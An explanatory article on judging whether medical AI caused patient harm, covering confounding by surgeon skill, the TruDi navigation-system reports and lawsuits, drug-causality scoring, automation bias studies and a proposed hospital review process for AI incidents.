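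An AI update to an existing product creates the same problem. Surgeons have had more practice with the product by the time the update arrives, which would make the AI look safer than it is. But if the update changes the screens they rely on, even experts may make more mistakes for a few months, which would make the AI look more dangerous than it will be once they adjust.

### What 14 years of robot reports could not attribute

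Surgical robots had this difficulty before anyone added AI to them. The surgeon sits at a console, and the robot translates hand movements into instrument movements inside the patient. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) found 10,624 reports on these systems in MAUDE from 2000 to 2013, including 8,061 malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. US surgeons performed more than 1.7 million robotic operations in that period. A later review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, treats the study as the most comprehensive source of adverse event data on robotic surgery.

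The team read 86 reports of deaths and 410 of injuries, all from before 2013, and recorded the cause that each reporter gave.

| Cause given | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Device malfunction | None listed | 254 (62%) |
| Mistake by the surgeon or staff | 6 (7%) | 29 (7%) |
| Inherent risk of surgery, or the patient's history | 53 (62%) | 16 (4%) |
| Other, such as poor positioning of the patient | None listed | 34 (8%) |
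| No cause given | 27 (31%) | 77 (19%) |

The 7% figure for mistakes is probably too low. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of all the reports, and Alemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that harm from human error is less likely to reach MAUDE than harm from a device fault. They also cite a smaller review of 50 injuries and deaths in robotic gynaecology, in which Manoucheri and colleagues put operator error at 21% and technical failure at 14%.

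The classification of the deaths also depended on judgement. An earlier version of the paper, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015), listed 19 of the same 86 deaths under inherent risks and left 24 uncategorised. The published version listed 43, apparently because it put those 24 in a broader category of "inherent risks and complications". A complication such as heavy bleeding can follow from a difficult operation, a clumsy cut or a faulty instrument, so the new label does not show whether skill played a part.

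Some events had several causes. In one heart operation, an electronic part failed and the robot stopped with an unrecoverable error. The team had not had enough training to deal with such a failure, and the surgeon chose to operate the camera by hand instead of switching to another technique. The operation ran very long and the patient was injured. The patient would probably have been unharmed if the part had not failed, but might also have been unharmed with a better-prepared team. An analyst who must choose either "device" or "surgeon" as the cause will leave out the other.

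Comparisons between types of surgery were also hard to interpret. From 2007 to 2013, there were 52.2 reports of deaths per 100,000 robotic operations on the heart, chest, head and neck, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. Heart operations are more dangerous with or without a robot, but heart surgeons also used robots less and so had less practice with them. The reports did not contain enough detail to separate the two explanations. Alemzadeh and colleagues state that they could not assess how much the expertise of surgical teams had affected the trends.

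### How skill can make a harmless AI look dangerous

Suppose surgeons perform 30,000 operations with a navigation system whose AI function they can switch on or off. There are 40 harms in the 20,000 operations with the AI on and 10 in the 10,000 with it off, so the harm rate is twice as high with the AI on. But novices like the extra help and use the AI much more often than experts do.

| | AI on | AI off | Ratio of rates |
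|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 36 harms in 15,000 (2.4 per 1,000) | 3 harms in 1,250 (2.4 per 1,000) | 1 |
| Experts | 4 harms in 5,000 (0.8 per 1,000) | 7 harms in 8,750 (0.8 per 1,000) | 1 |
| Everyone | 40 harms in 20,000 (2.0 per 1,000) | 10 harms in 10,000 (1.0 per 1,000) | 2 |

Novices have the same rate of harm whether the AI is on or off, and so do experts. The overall rates differ only because novices performed 75% of the operations with the AI on and 12.5% of those with it off:

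AI on: (0.75 × 2.4) + (0.25 × 0.8) = 2.0 per 1,000

AI off: (0.125 × 2.4) + (0.875 × 0.8) = 1.0 per 1,000

*Stratification* means splitting the data into groups that are alike in some respect and comparing within each group. Here it removes the distortion due to skill, but it does not prove that the AI is harmless. Only three of the novices' patients were harmed with the AI off, and one or two more would have changed the result a great deal. Combining the two skill levels gives a ratio of 1 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 2.3, so the AI could still more than double the risk, or halve it.

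A regulator with only adverse event reports could not do this calculation. If people report one harm in ten, the regulator would receive four reports with the AI on and one with it off. Adding the surgeon's experience to all five reports would not be enough, because the calculation also needs the number of harmless operations that novices and experts performed with and without the AI, and nobody reports those.

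### How skill can hide a dangerous AI

Expert surgeons may be the first to adopt a new tool. They often perform more operations, so their hospitals have more reason to buy it. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, top-rated surgeons performed about 240 weight-loss operations a year and bottom-rated surgeons about 105. Suppose experts use the AI most and it raises everyone's risk by 50%.

| | AI on | AI off | Ratio of rates |
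|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 9 harms in 2,500 (3.6 per 1,000) | 18 harms in 7,500 (2.4 per 1,000) | 1.5 |
| Experts | 21 harms in 17,500 (1.2 per 1,000) | 2 harms in 2,500 (0.8 per 1,000) | 1.5 |
| Everyone | 30 harms in 20,000 (1.5 per 1,000) | 20 harms in 10,000 (2.0 per 1,000) | 0.75 |

The AI now appears to cut harm by a quarter, although it caused 10 of the 30 harms that occurred with it on. This error may do more damage than a false alarm, because nobody has a reason to investigate a reassuring result, while a false alarm prompts an investigation that may find the AI is safe. The danger would be noticed only when less skilled surgeons began to use the product, which might by then be in hundreds of hospitals.

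### When AI changes skill

The AI may change a surgeon's skill, which has so far been treated as fixed before the AI arrived. Surgeons who can follow a path on a screen may get less practice at recognising anatomy themselves, and they may look less carefully while the AI is on. In the simulations that Ratwani described, most physicians failed to notice errors in AI-written drafts. The AI may also change who operates, if a hospital decides that less experienced surgeons can safely do difficult cases with the AI's help.

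Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied whether doctors who examine the bowel with a camera became less skilled at finding adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, after they began working with AI. Four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and then performed some examinations with it and some without. The researchers looked only at examinations without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

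The drop was six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. It is worrying because each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the study was observational, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods in ways the adjustment did not capture. The study also can't distinguish a loss of skill from reduced attention when the AI was off. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations, so inattention is perhaps the more likely explanation. The researchers counted adenomas, not later cancers, so the study does not establish how much harm resulted.

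If AI reduces surgeons' skill, adjusting for skill can hide the harm. Suppose two groups of hospitals start with the same mix of surgeons, and skilled surgeons perform 8,750 of every 10,000 operations in each group. One group adopts AI. Two years later, some of its surgeons have lost skill, and researchers rate the skill of every surgeon in both groups.

| | Hospitals with AI | Hospitals without AI | Ratio of rates |
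|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons now rated low | 12 harms in 5,000 | 3 harms in 1,250 | 1 |
| Surgeons now rated high | 4 harms in 5,000 | 7 harms in 8,750 | 1 |
| Everyone | 16 harms in 10,000 | 10 harms in 10,000 | 1.6 |

This table resembles the one in which novices preferred the AI, and stratification again gives a ratio of 1. But here the overall ratio of 1.6 is the right answer, because the AI caused the loss of skill and therefore six additional harms. Researchers cannot tell which analysis is correct from the numbers alone; they have to know whether the difference in skill existed before the AI was introduced.

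Adjusting for later skill can even make a harmful AI look beneficial. Surgeons who still earn a high rating after two years of relying on AI may have been exceptionally good to begin with. Comparing them with surgeons at other hospitals who have the same rating would match exceptional surgeons with merely good ones and wrongly attribute the effect of their greater talent to the AI.

The safest course is to adjust for skill measured before adoption and to study later changes in skill as a possible effect of the AI. Analysts still have to decide what counts as harm from AI. Habits formed while the AI was on might lead a surgeon to miss a growth when it is off. The AI would not have malfunctioned or even been running, but the harm might not have happened if the hospital had never bought it. An event report would almost certainly not mention the AI, and a record of the AI's state would correctly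 show that it was off.

### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on the market for about three years when Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. According to Tuoi Tre News, FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. From then until November 2025, FDA received at least 100 reports, which described injuries to at least 10 people.

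The change in the yearly rate is:

before AI: 8 reports / 3 years ≈ 2.7 a year

after AI: 100 reports / 4 years = 25 a year

That is about a ninefold increase. Reports of injuries rose from one in three years to 10 in four. Even with numbers this small, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the underlying rate had been constant, the probability that no more than one of the 11 injuries would fall in the first three years is only about 1 in 50.

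Something changed, but we can't tell what from the count alone. If surgeons performed three times as many TruDi operations per year after 2021, and people became three times as likely to report a problem, reports would rise ninefold without any change in safety. The published counts don't include the number of operations, so nobody outside the company can check whether it rose that much.

A recall and the lawsuits may also have stimulated reporting. Morgan & Morgan, a personal-injury law firm, now tells patients how to check their medical records to see whether a surgeon used TruDi. The surgical robots are a precedent. Between 2006 and 2013, yearly reports on them rose about 32-fold while the number of operations rose tenfold. The manufacturer had changed its reporting practices in 2012, and news stories had raised doubts about safety. Reports of injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly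 level from 2007, so most of the additional reports were not evidence that operations had become more harmful.

Ordinary software changes are another possible cause, and FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) provides direct evidence of one. When surgeons used version 2.3.1 of the software with certain curettes (scraping instruments), a fault made the screen show the instrument's tip in the wrong place. Possible consequences included leaks of the fluid around the brain and damage to the base of the skull. FDA gave the cause as "Software Design Change" and did not mention AI in its record. Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed version 2.3.2.

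This matters because most of the reported injuries allegedly involved the same kind of error, in which TruDi showed surgeons the wrong location for their instruments. According to the company, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and finds the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. Locating instruments could be a separate function, although one patient's court petition alleged that the AI helps show surgeons where an instrument is. If it does, the AI could be responsible for some of the errors; otherwise, many of them probably came from other parts of the product. The recall cannot explain all the reports, because it covered only certain curettes and one software version. FDA lists 141 affected products, but calculating an injury rate would require the number of operations performed with each.

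Surgeons may also have used TruDi for more difficult operations after 2021, including some close to the eyes, the brain or a major artery, where a small error does more damage. If they took on these cases because they trusted the AI, its introduction could have increased harm even if the AI made no mistakes. If they would have taken on these cases anyway, case difficulty would be an ordinary confounder.

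Two of the reported injuries were strokes that allegedly followed damage to a carotid artery, which supplies blood to the brain. They occurred in June 2022 and May 2023. Both patients have sued, and their suits name the same surgeon. Two strokes among one surgeon's patients are weaker evidence against a device than two among the patients of unrelated surgeons, because that surgeon's technique, patients or hospital could have contributed to both.

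That does not mean the surgeon was at fault. The surgeon had been a paid consultant to Acclarent since 2014 and may have used TruDi far more often than most. Even a highly skilled surgeon who performs thousands of operations will encounter rare complications that a surgeon with fifty operations may never see. To judge whether two strokes were unusual, an investigator would need to know how many operations the surgeon performed with and without TruDi, and how difficult they were. These two cases also cannot account for most of the increase. Without them, at least 98 reports and eight injuries remain, and the public reports do not identify who was operating.

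### What the TruDi lawsuits have established

One of the patients tried to find out what had gone wrong before she sued anyone. According to Manatt's *AI Litigation Update*, she asked a Texas court in August 2023 for permission to gather evidence, including from the surgeon and the maker of a non-AI device also used in the operation. She then sought testimony from Acclarent, and an appeals court considered that request in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024). The patient wanted to determine whether the cause was the surgeon's negligence, a mistake by the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the navigation device, particularly in its use of AI.

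The patient's lawyer told the court that the evidence so far was inconclusive. The surgeon's records suggested that the surgeon had not realised the carotid artery was nearby, and the monitoring company's representative indicated that its equipment had seemed to work properly. This evidence is compatible with a misleading display, but also with a surgeon who became disoriented while the display was correct. Acclarent offered a statement identifying the AI's supplier and explaining whether FDA had approved its addition. The lawyer also wanted to question a company representative.

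The trial court ordered Acclarent to testify and produce documents, but in June 2024 the appeals court told the trial court to withdraw the order because the patient had not shown that the benefit of questioning the company before a lawsuit outweighed the burden. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether the AI was defective. The patient therefore had to decide whether to sue before she could see the records that might have shown which explanation was correct.

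She did sue, and the other patient filed a separate suit in federal court. One suit alleges that TruDi was arguably safer before the company added AI. The other alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Even if that is true, the figure would be hard to interpret without knowing what the company was measuring. Labelling small structures correctly 80% of the time is very different from showing an instrument in the wrong place one time in five. Reuters could not verify the allegations.

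Acclarent has denied the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when an adverse event occurred. It said there was "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between the system or its AI and any alleged injury. Integra is right that the reports can't establish causation, but they can't show that the AI was safe either, and Integra has much better access than anyone else to the data that might. Both suits were still under way in February 2026.

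### Designs that separate skill from AI

A *within-surgeon comparison* uses surgeons as their own controls, much as the self-controlled vaccine studies use patients. Researchers compare each surgeon's operations with the AI on and with it off, then combine the results across surgeons. The method uses data only from surgeons who work both ways, so it excludes hospitals where the AI is always on.

Surgeons might switch the AI on for their hardest cases, which would make it look harmful. Researchers can prevent this by randomly choosing which operations or days will use AI, but that does not solve the problem of lost skill. Suppose the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 25% of the patients they examined with AI. The AI would seem to help, because they found adenomas in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the same months. But both figures would be lower than the 28.4% they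 achieved before the AI arrived. A within-surgeon study therefore needs results from before adoption.

In a *staggered rollout*, hospitals adopt the AI at different times, ideally in random order. Hospitals still waiting for the AI show what would have happened without it. Suppose harm is rising by two cases per 10,000 operations each year for unrelated reasons, and the AI adds six.

| Harms per 10,000 operations | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
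|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, which adopts AI at the start of year 2 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| Group B, which adopts AI at the start of year 3 | 14 | 16 | 24 |

Group B has less skilled surgeons, so its rate is higher to begin with. A simple comparison in year 2 would make the AI look harmless, because group A has 18 harms and group B has 16. Comparing changes gives a better answer:

effect of AI = change in group A − change in group B = (18 − 10) − (16 − 14) = 6

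The constant difference in skill cancels out, and so does the rise that affected every hospital. Comparing year 3 with year 2 gives the same answer, because group B's rate rises by eight and group A's by two. The calculation would fail if something else changed in only one group, for example if several senior surgeons left it.

Gradual loss of skill would also distort the later comparison. If group A's surgeons became less skilled in their second year with AI, the group's rate might rise by six instead of two between years 2 and 3. The estimated effect in group B would then be only two (8 − 6), even though the AI had become more harmful. Researchers can avoid this by comparing new adopters only with hospitals that have not yet adopted the AI, and by reporting results separately for each year of use. They need to keep some hospitals waiting to adopt it long enough for slow changes to appear.

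All these designs need many operations when serious harm is rare. If it usually occurs in one of every 1,000 operations, researchers would need about 25,000 operations with AI and 25,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Few manufacturers of a specialised surgical product could provide data on that many operations quickly.

More frequent measures can give an earlier answer. For a navigation system, engineers could place an instrument at known points in a model head and compare its true position with the position shown on the screen, before and after the AI update. The surgeon's skill would not affect the result. To learn whether surgeons notice when the display is wrong, researchers could put deliberate errors in some of the displays and ask novices and experts to operate on the same model.

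## Judging whether AI caused harm in a single case

When a patient is injured, someone has to judge the cause from the available records because the hospital cannot wait for a large study. Drug and vaccine safety experts have made such judgements for decades, and their methods are a useful starting point for cases where AI may have caused harm.

### How assessors judge drugs and vaccines

In 1981, Naranjo and colleagues at the University of Toronto published a ten-question score for judging whether a drug caused a suspected reaction. LiverTox, a US government reference on liver injury from drugs, lists the points for each answer. An answer of "don't know" scores zero.

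| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Do conclusive reports of this reaction already exist? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the event come after the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could another cause have produced it alone? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
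| Did the patient have a toxic level of the drug in the blood? | +1 | 0 |
| Did the severity rise or fall with the dose? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful". Suppose a patient gets a rash after starting an antibiotic (2 points) that often causes rashes (1). A nurse records the rash (1), it fades when the patient stops the drug (1), and doctors rule out other causes (2). The total is 7, or "probable". If the patient took the drug again and the rash returned, the total would be 9, or "definite". If the patient instead had a virus that could explain the rash, the total would drop from 7 to 4, or "possible".

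The WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, uses six categories instead of points. Assessors choose between "certain", "probable", "possible", "unlikely", "conditional" (awaiting more information) and "unassessable". *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods* (Mouton, Mehta and colleagues, 2017) describes the guidance as intentionally not explicit. "Certain" requires that the reaction came back when the patient took the drug again. Doctors have good reason not to try that, and *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of it in only 0.4% of the drug reports that the FDA released in 2024.

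For vaccines, WHO's *Causality assessment of an adverse event following immunization (AEFI)* (2019) separates whether the vaccine can cause this kind of event ("Can it?") from whether it caused the event in this person ("Did it?"). The first question takes population studies to answer. Assessors confirm the diagnosis and check that the vaccine came first. They then look for other causes, a known link with the vaccine or with a mistake in giving it, a plausible delay between vaccination and the event, and evidence against a link. They classify the event as consistent with a causal link, inconsistent with one, or indeterminate, or as unclassifiable if key information is missing.

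Occasionally a laboratory test settles whether a product caused harm. Doctors suspected one measles, mumps and rubella vaccine in at least 311 cases of meningitis, and laboratories found the vaccine's mumps virus in the spinal fluid of 96 of those patients. More often the answer depends on what researchers know at the time. WHO notes that a case of narcolepsy after the pandemic flu vaccine Pandemrix would have counted as coincidental or indeterminate before 2010, when researchers established a link. Investigators could classify harm from an AI failure that nobody has yet recognised the same way, so they should keep the records of cases they could not resolve.

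### How far assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with *kappa*, which allows for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors agree on 70% of cases and chance would produce 40%, kappa is 0.5. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Gallagher, Kirkham and colleagues (2011), in *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, had seven assessors apply the Naranjo score to 80 suspected reactions. Only 12 of the 560 assessments came out as "definite", although the assessors unanimously considered several of the cases definite. The researchers complained that nobody had justified the score's point values and that it was hard to answer "no" to the question about other causes. They designed a flowchart, the Liverpool tool, to replace the Naranjo score.

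| Method | Who used it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Naranjo | Its developers | 0.64 to 0.71 |
| Naranjo | Gallagher and colleagues | 0.44 to 0.45 |
| Naranjo | Two reviewers of 225 liver injuries | 0.17 |
| Liverpool tool | Its developers, on 40 new cases | 0.60 |
| Liverpool tool | Mouton and colleagues, on 48 cases | 0.27 |
| WHO-UMC | Mouton and colleagues, on the same 48 cases | 0.61 |

For each scoring tool, the developers agreed with one another much more than later users did, probably because they had settled many doubtful points in conversation without writing them down. In Ha and colleagues' study, three experts using the WHO-UMC system missed their agreement target of 0.5 in a first trial. After discussing how to interpret the criteria, they reached 0.64 in a second trial and 0.76 in the main study. A shared interpretation makes experts' judgements more consistent, but the judgements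 can still be wrong if the interpretation is mistaken.

### The same steps for an AI component

Each step has a rough counterpart for AI.

| Step | Drug or vaccine | AI component | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | A known reaction | A known failure of this model version | An update can add or remove failures |
| Timing | The event follows the dose | The user saw the output before deciding | A log may not show whether anyone read the output |
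| Stopping | Symptoms fade | The harm stops when the function is off | This works only for repeated harm |
| Giving it again | Symptoms return | A replay produces the same wrong output | This tests the output, not its effect on the patient |
| Alternative causes | Illness, other drugs | Illness, the user's skill, other software, a poor image | Several causes may have acted together |

The drug methods fit the last row worst. Under LiverTox's instructions, assessors score each suspected drug separately and treat the one with the highest score as the cause. But when triage software misses a bleed and a tired radiologist trusts the software's reading order, neither may have been enough to cause harm alone. An assessor who scored the radiologist as an "alternative cause" would lower the AI's score because the radiologist relied on it, even though the AI caused harm through that reliance.

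### Replaying the case

Replaying the case through the model can stand in for giving a drug again, and it puts no patient at risk. The investigator needs the input exactly as the model received it, after any resizing or filtering of an image. The investigator also needs a log of the original output and the exact model version and settings, such as the alert threshold or a vendor's standing instructions to a language model.

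Without that log, replaying the stored scan shows what the model does now, but not what the radiologist saw that night. So the investigator first reruns the case unchanged and checks the result against the log. If the two match, the investigator can change one thing at a time. In IMDRF's pneumonia example, running the X-ray through both version 2.2 and version 2.3 would have shown whether the update caused the miss.

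Replay is impossible if the vendor has replaced the model and kept no copy. It is also less informative for models whose outputs vary. Ha and colleagues put each case to several language models five times with the randomness setting at zero. The answers still varied, and agreement between runs (kappa) ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 depending on the model and prompt. An investigator who reran such a model once and got a safe answer would learn very little. Even 20 safe answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

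A subtler problem arises when the AI's earlier advice has affected its later inputs. Suppose an insulin pump's AI gives too much insulin at 2:00, and the patient's blood sugar is dangerously low by 4:00. The investigator replays the afternoon with a corrected model, which gives a smaller dose at 2:00. The replay can't use the stored readings after that point, because they come from a patient who had the larger dose. The investigator would have to simulate how the patient's blood sugar would have responded to the smaller dose, and the conclusion would depend on the simulation's accuracy.

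### From a wrong output to a harm

Even a perfect replay establishes only that the output was wrong. The output caused harm only if it changed someone's decision, that decision changed the patient's care, and the change in care affected the patient's outcome.

Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026), in *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, describe an invented patient with rheumatoid arthritis who asks a new doctor for more methotrexate. People with this condition normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. Her old records omit the frequency, and the label on her pill bottle reads "daily". Given these details, the language model Claude Opus 4.7 recommended refilling the prescription at a daily dose, with routine monitoring.

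The example stops there. Suppose the doctor signs the prescription and the woman later goes to hospital with methotrexate poisoning. An investigator would have to ask what would have happened otherwise at each link:

| Link | Question |
|---|---|
| Output | Would a correctly working model have warned about the daily dose? |
| Decision | Would the doctor have copied the bottle's label without any AI? |
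| Action | Would the pharmacist normally have caught the prescription? |
| Harm | Was she already ill from the daily doses she had been taking? |

Some invented probabilities show how much the answers matter. Suppose doctors prescribe the daily dose 90% of the time after the wrong advice, 40% of the time with no AI, and 5% of the time after a correct warning. Suppose also that pharmacists miss the error 30% of the time, and that half the patients who then take the drug daily are seriously harmed.

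Wrong advice: 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 13.5%

No AI: 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 6%

Correct warning: 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.75%

The wrong advice more than doubles the risk compared with no AI, and multiplies it by 18 compared with a correct warning. The pharmacist's error rate affects all three figures equally, so it cancels out of both ratios. It still matters for prevention, because better pharmacy checks would reduce the harm whatever the model recommended.

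### When clinicians follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, ran an experiment that reveals more about individual decisions. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published figures make it possible to work out what happened in all 736 decisions:

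| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 decisions, 6 ended wrong | 48 decisions, 17 ended wrong |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 decisions, 61 ended wrong | 44 decisions, 44 ended wrong |

The AI was wrong in 92 decisions. In 17 of them, its error led the physician to change a right answer to a wrong one, and in 31 the physician kept the right answer. In the other 44, the physician was already wrong before seeing the AI's answer, so the error made no difference compared with having no AI. It probably did make a difference compared with having a correct AI, because physicians who were wrong at first took up correct advice 64% of the time. At that rate, correct advice would have led physicians to the right answer in about 28 of the 44.

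The table also includes 61 decisions in which the physician overrode a correct AI answer and kept their own wrong one. If the cases had involved real patients, a report that "AI was in use" would have been accurate for all 128 wrong final answers, including the 67 in which the AI was right.

Physicians with the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported it, compared with 2 of 25 when no citation seemed to. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the errors that looked well supported may also have been more plausible in other ways. The physicians also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them harder to persuade than doctors who see the advice first.

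Other studies report much lower figures, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong only 120 times, so this happened in 10% of the cases where it could have. The 10% figure is the relevant one for an investigator who already knows the output was wrong.

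Chanda and colleagues could make their table because they knew what physicians had answered before seeing the AI's answer. Hospitals seldom have this information, so an investigator usually has to ask the physician afterwards, when the physician knows how the case ended and may be afraid of blame.

### The label "user error"

Manufacturers sometimes attribute a harm to the user, as when people took a "normal" result from a home heart monitor to mean they weren't having a heart attack. Even if the user did make a mistake, attributing the harm to them can hide the device's part in it.

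One argument is that harm from foreseeable misuse should be attributed to the device. If two-thirds of physicians defer to a wrong answer with a convincing citation, the manufacturer can predict that many users will do so. It can also change the display for every hospital at once, which would probably work better than telling thousands of busy people to be more careful. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of aviation, medical and military studies, which attributed over-reliance on automation to how people divide their attention. On that account, over-reliance is predictable when people have a usually reliable machine and a lot of other work.

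The reply is that clinicians still make the final decision. They can examine the patient and may have information the model lacks. The manufacturer doesn't control staffing or training, and if it were responsible for every misreading, hospitals would have less reason to check outputs. Physicians can also reject bad advice, as they did in 31 of the 48 cases where they had started with the right answer.

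The reply is strongest when checking was quick and the clinician had the information to do it. It is much weaker for triage software, which is meant to let radiologists put off reading some scans without looking at them first. A radiologist who had to check every low-priority scan immediately would get no benefit from the software.

Reviewers are unlikely to agree on whether a clinician should have caught an AI's error, which is much the same question as whether an adverse event was preventable. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* compared different doctors' reviews of 19 hospital records. The doctors agreed fairly well on whether an adverse event had occurred (kappa 0.66) but hardly better than chance on whether it was preventable (kappa 0.03). Six reviewers in *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* agreed more on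 whether drug reactions were avoidable, but their kappa was still only 0.31.

WHO's vaccine manual avoids some of this difficulty. It treats mistakes in storing, prescribing or giving a vaccine as a separate category of cause. Events caused by these mistakes are classed as consistent with a causal link to immunization, not as coincidental, even if the vaccine itself was sound. An AI equivalent would be a category for harm caused by the way people used a correct or ordinary output, separate from both model error and harm unrelated to the AI. The home heart monitor case would fit there, and HeartFlow's report of an analyst's mistake might too.

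### From a relative risk to one patient

Sometimes an investigator has no log or replay but does have a good study. The *relative risk* (RR) is the risk of harm with the AI divided by the risk without it. The *probability of causation* is the chance that the AI caused the harm in one injured patient:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

If 100 of every 100,000 patients are harmed without the AI and 150 with it, the relative risk (RR) is 1.5. Of the 150 harmed patients, 50 are extra, so the probability that the AI caused any one patient's injury is 50 ÷ 150, or one third. Civil courts usually ask whether a cause is more likely than not, which requires an RR above 2 by this calculation. For an infant who developed a bowel blockage three to seven days after a first dose of RotaShield, the RR was 37, which gives a 97% probability that the vaccine caused it.

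The formula assumes that the study measured the true effect of the AI, without confounding by surgeons' skill or anything else. It also assumes that the patient resembles those in the study and that the model is the same version the study tested.

The formula also makes the less obvious assumption that the AI never prevents harm. Suppose the AI prevents 30 of the original 100 harms and causes 80 new ones. The total is still 150 and the RR is still 1.5, but the AI caused 80 of the 150, or 53%. Triage software inevitably both prevents and causes harm to some extent, because it moves some patients forward by moving others back. If the software helped and harmed equal numbers, the RR would be 1 and the formula would give zero for every patient, including those the software had harmed.

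Evidence about an individual case can greatly change the probability that the AI caused the harm, so a log can help an injured patient more than a larger study would. Suppose the AI prevents no harm and causes harm only through wrong outputs, and logs show that its output was wrong for 60 of the 150 harmed patients. All 50 extra harms must be among those 60, so the probability rises to 83% for them and falls to zero for the other 90.

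### A review process for hospitals

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they discuss deaths and complications to learn from them without assigning blame. In September 2026, Mui and colleagues proposed a version for clinical AI. A review can begin with a harm, a near miss, or a case in which the AI's role is plausible but uncertain.

Clinicians fill in 12 fields, including the AI tool, the user's role, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, the observed failure and the potential harm. Investigators then try to add 10 more, such as the model version and configuration, where the input data came from, whether logs exist, and whether the hospital had approved this use. A review can go ahead without the technical details. If nobody can find the logs or identify the version, the reviewers record that as a weakness for the hospital to fix.

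The reviewers then classify the case in four parts. In the methotrexate example, the trigger was the incomplete medication history and the label on the bottle. The mechanism was the model's failure to recognise a dangerous dose, and the clinical pathway was an inappropriate recommendation. The corrective actions included an automatic check on how often patients take methotrexate and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills. Each action must have a deadline and a person responsible for it.

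The 12 fields proposed by Mui and colleagues would produce far better evidence than a typical device report, but they omit two facts an investigator needs to judge whether the AI's output affected the clinician's decision. Mui and colleagues write that clinicians should record the action taken, but none of the fields covers it. The "expected safe output" allows a comparison with a correctly working model, but no field covers what the clinician would have done without AI.

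The only test so far of Mui and colleagues' method used five invented cases. Two reviewers made four classifications per case and agreed on all 20. Their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, and the developers of the Naranjo score and the Liverpool tool also agreed unusually well when using their own tools. All five cases involved a clear error by a language model, with the full input and output available. None included a clinician's decision or an injured patient, so the test did not cover the hardest part of attribution. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing in real hospitals.

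### Who investigates

The manufacturer has to investigate reports about its own device. It has the best access to the evidence, but also the most to lose from finding that its model was at fault. A finding of "user error" or "cause not established" costs it less than a recall or a lost lawsuit. Even an honest company can stop looking once it finds an explanation that suits it.

Hospitals, by contrast, are tempted to blame the software, because this protects their staff and may draw attention away from a decision to leave one radiologist covering the whole night.

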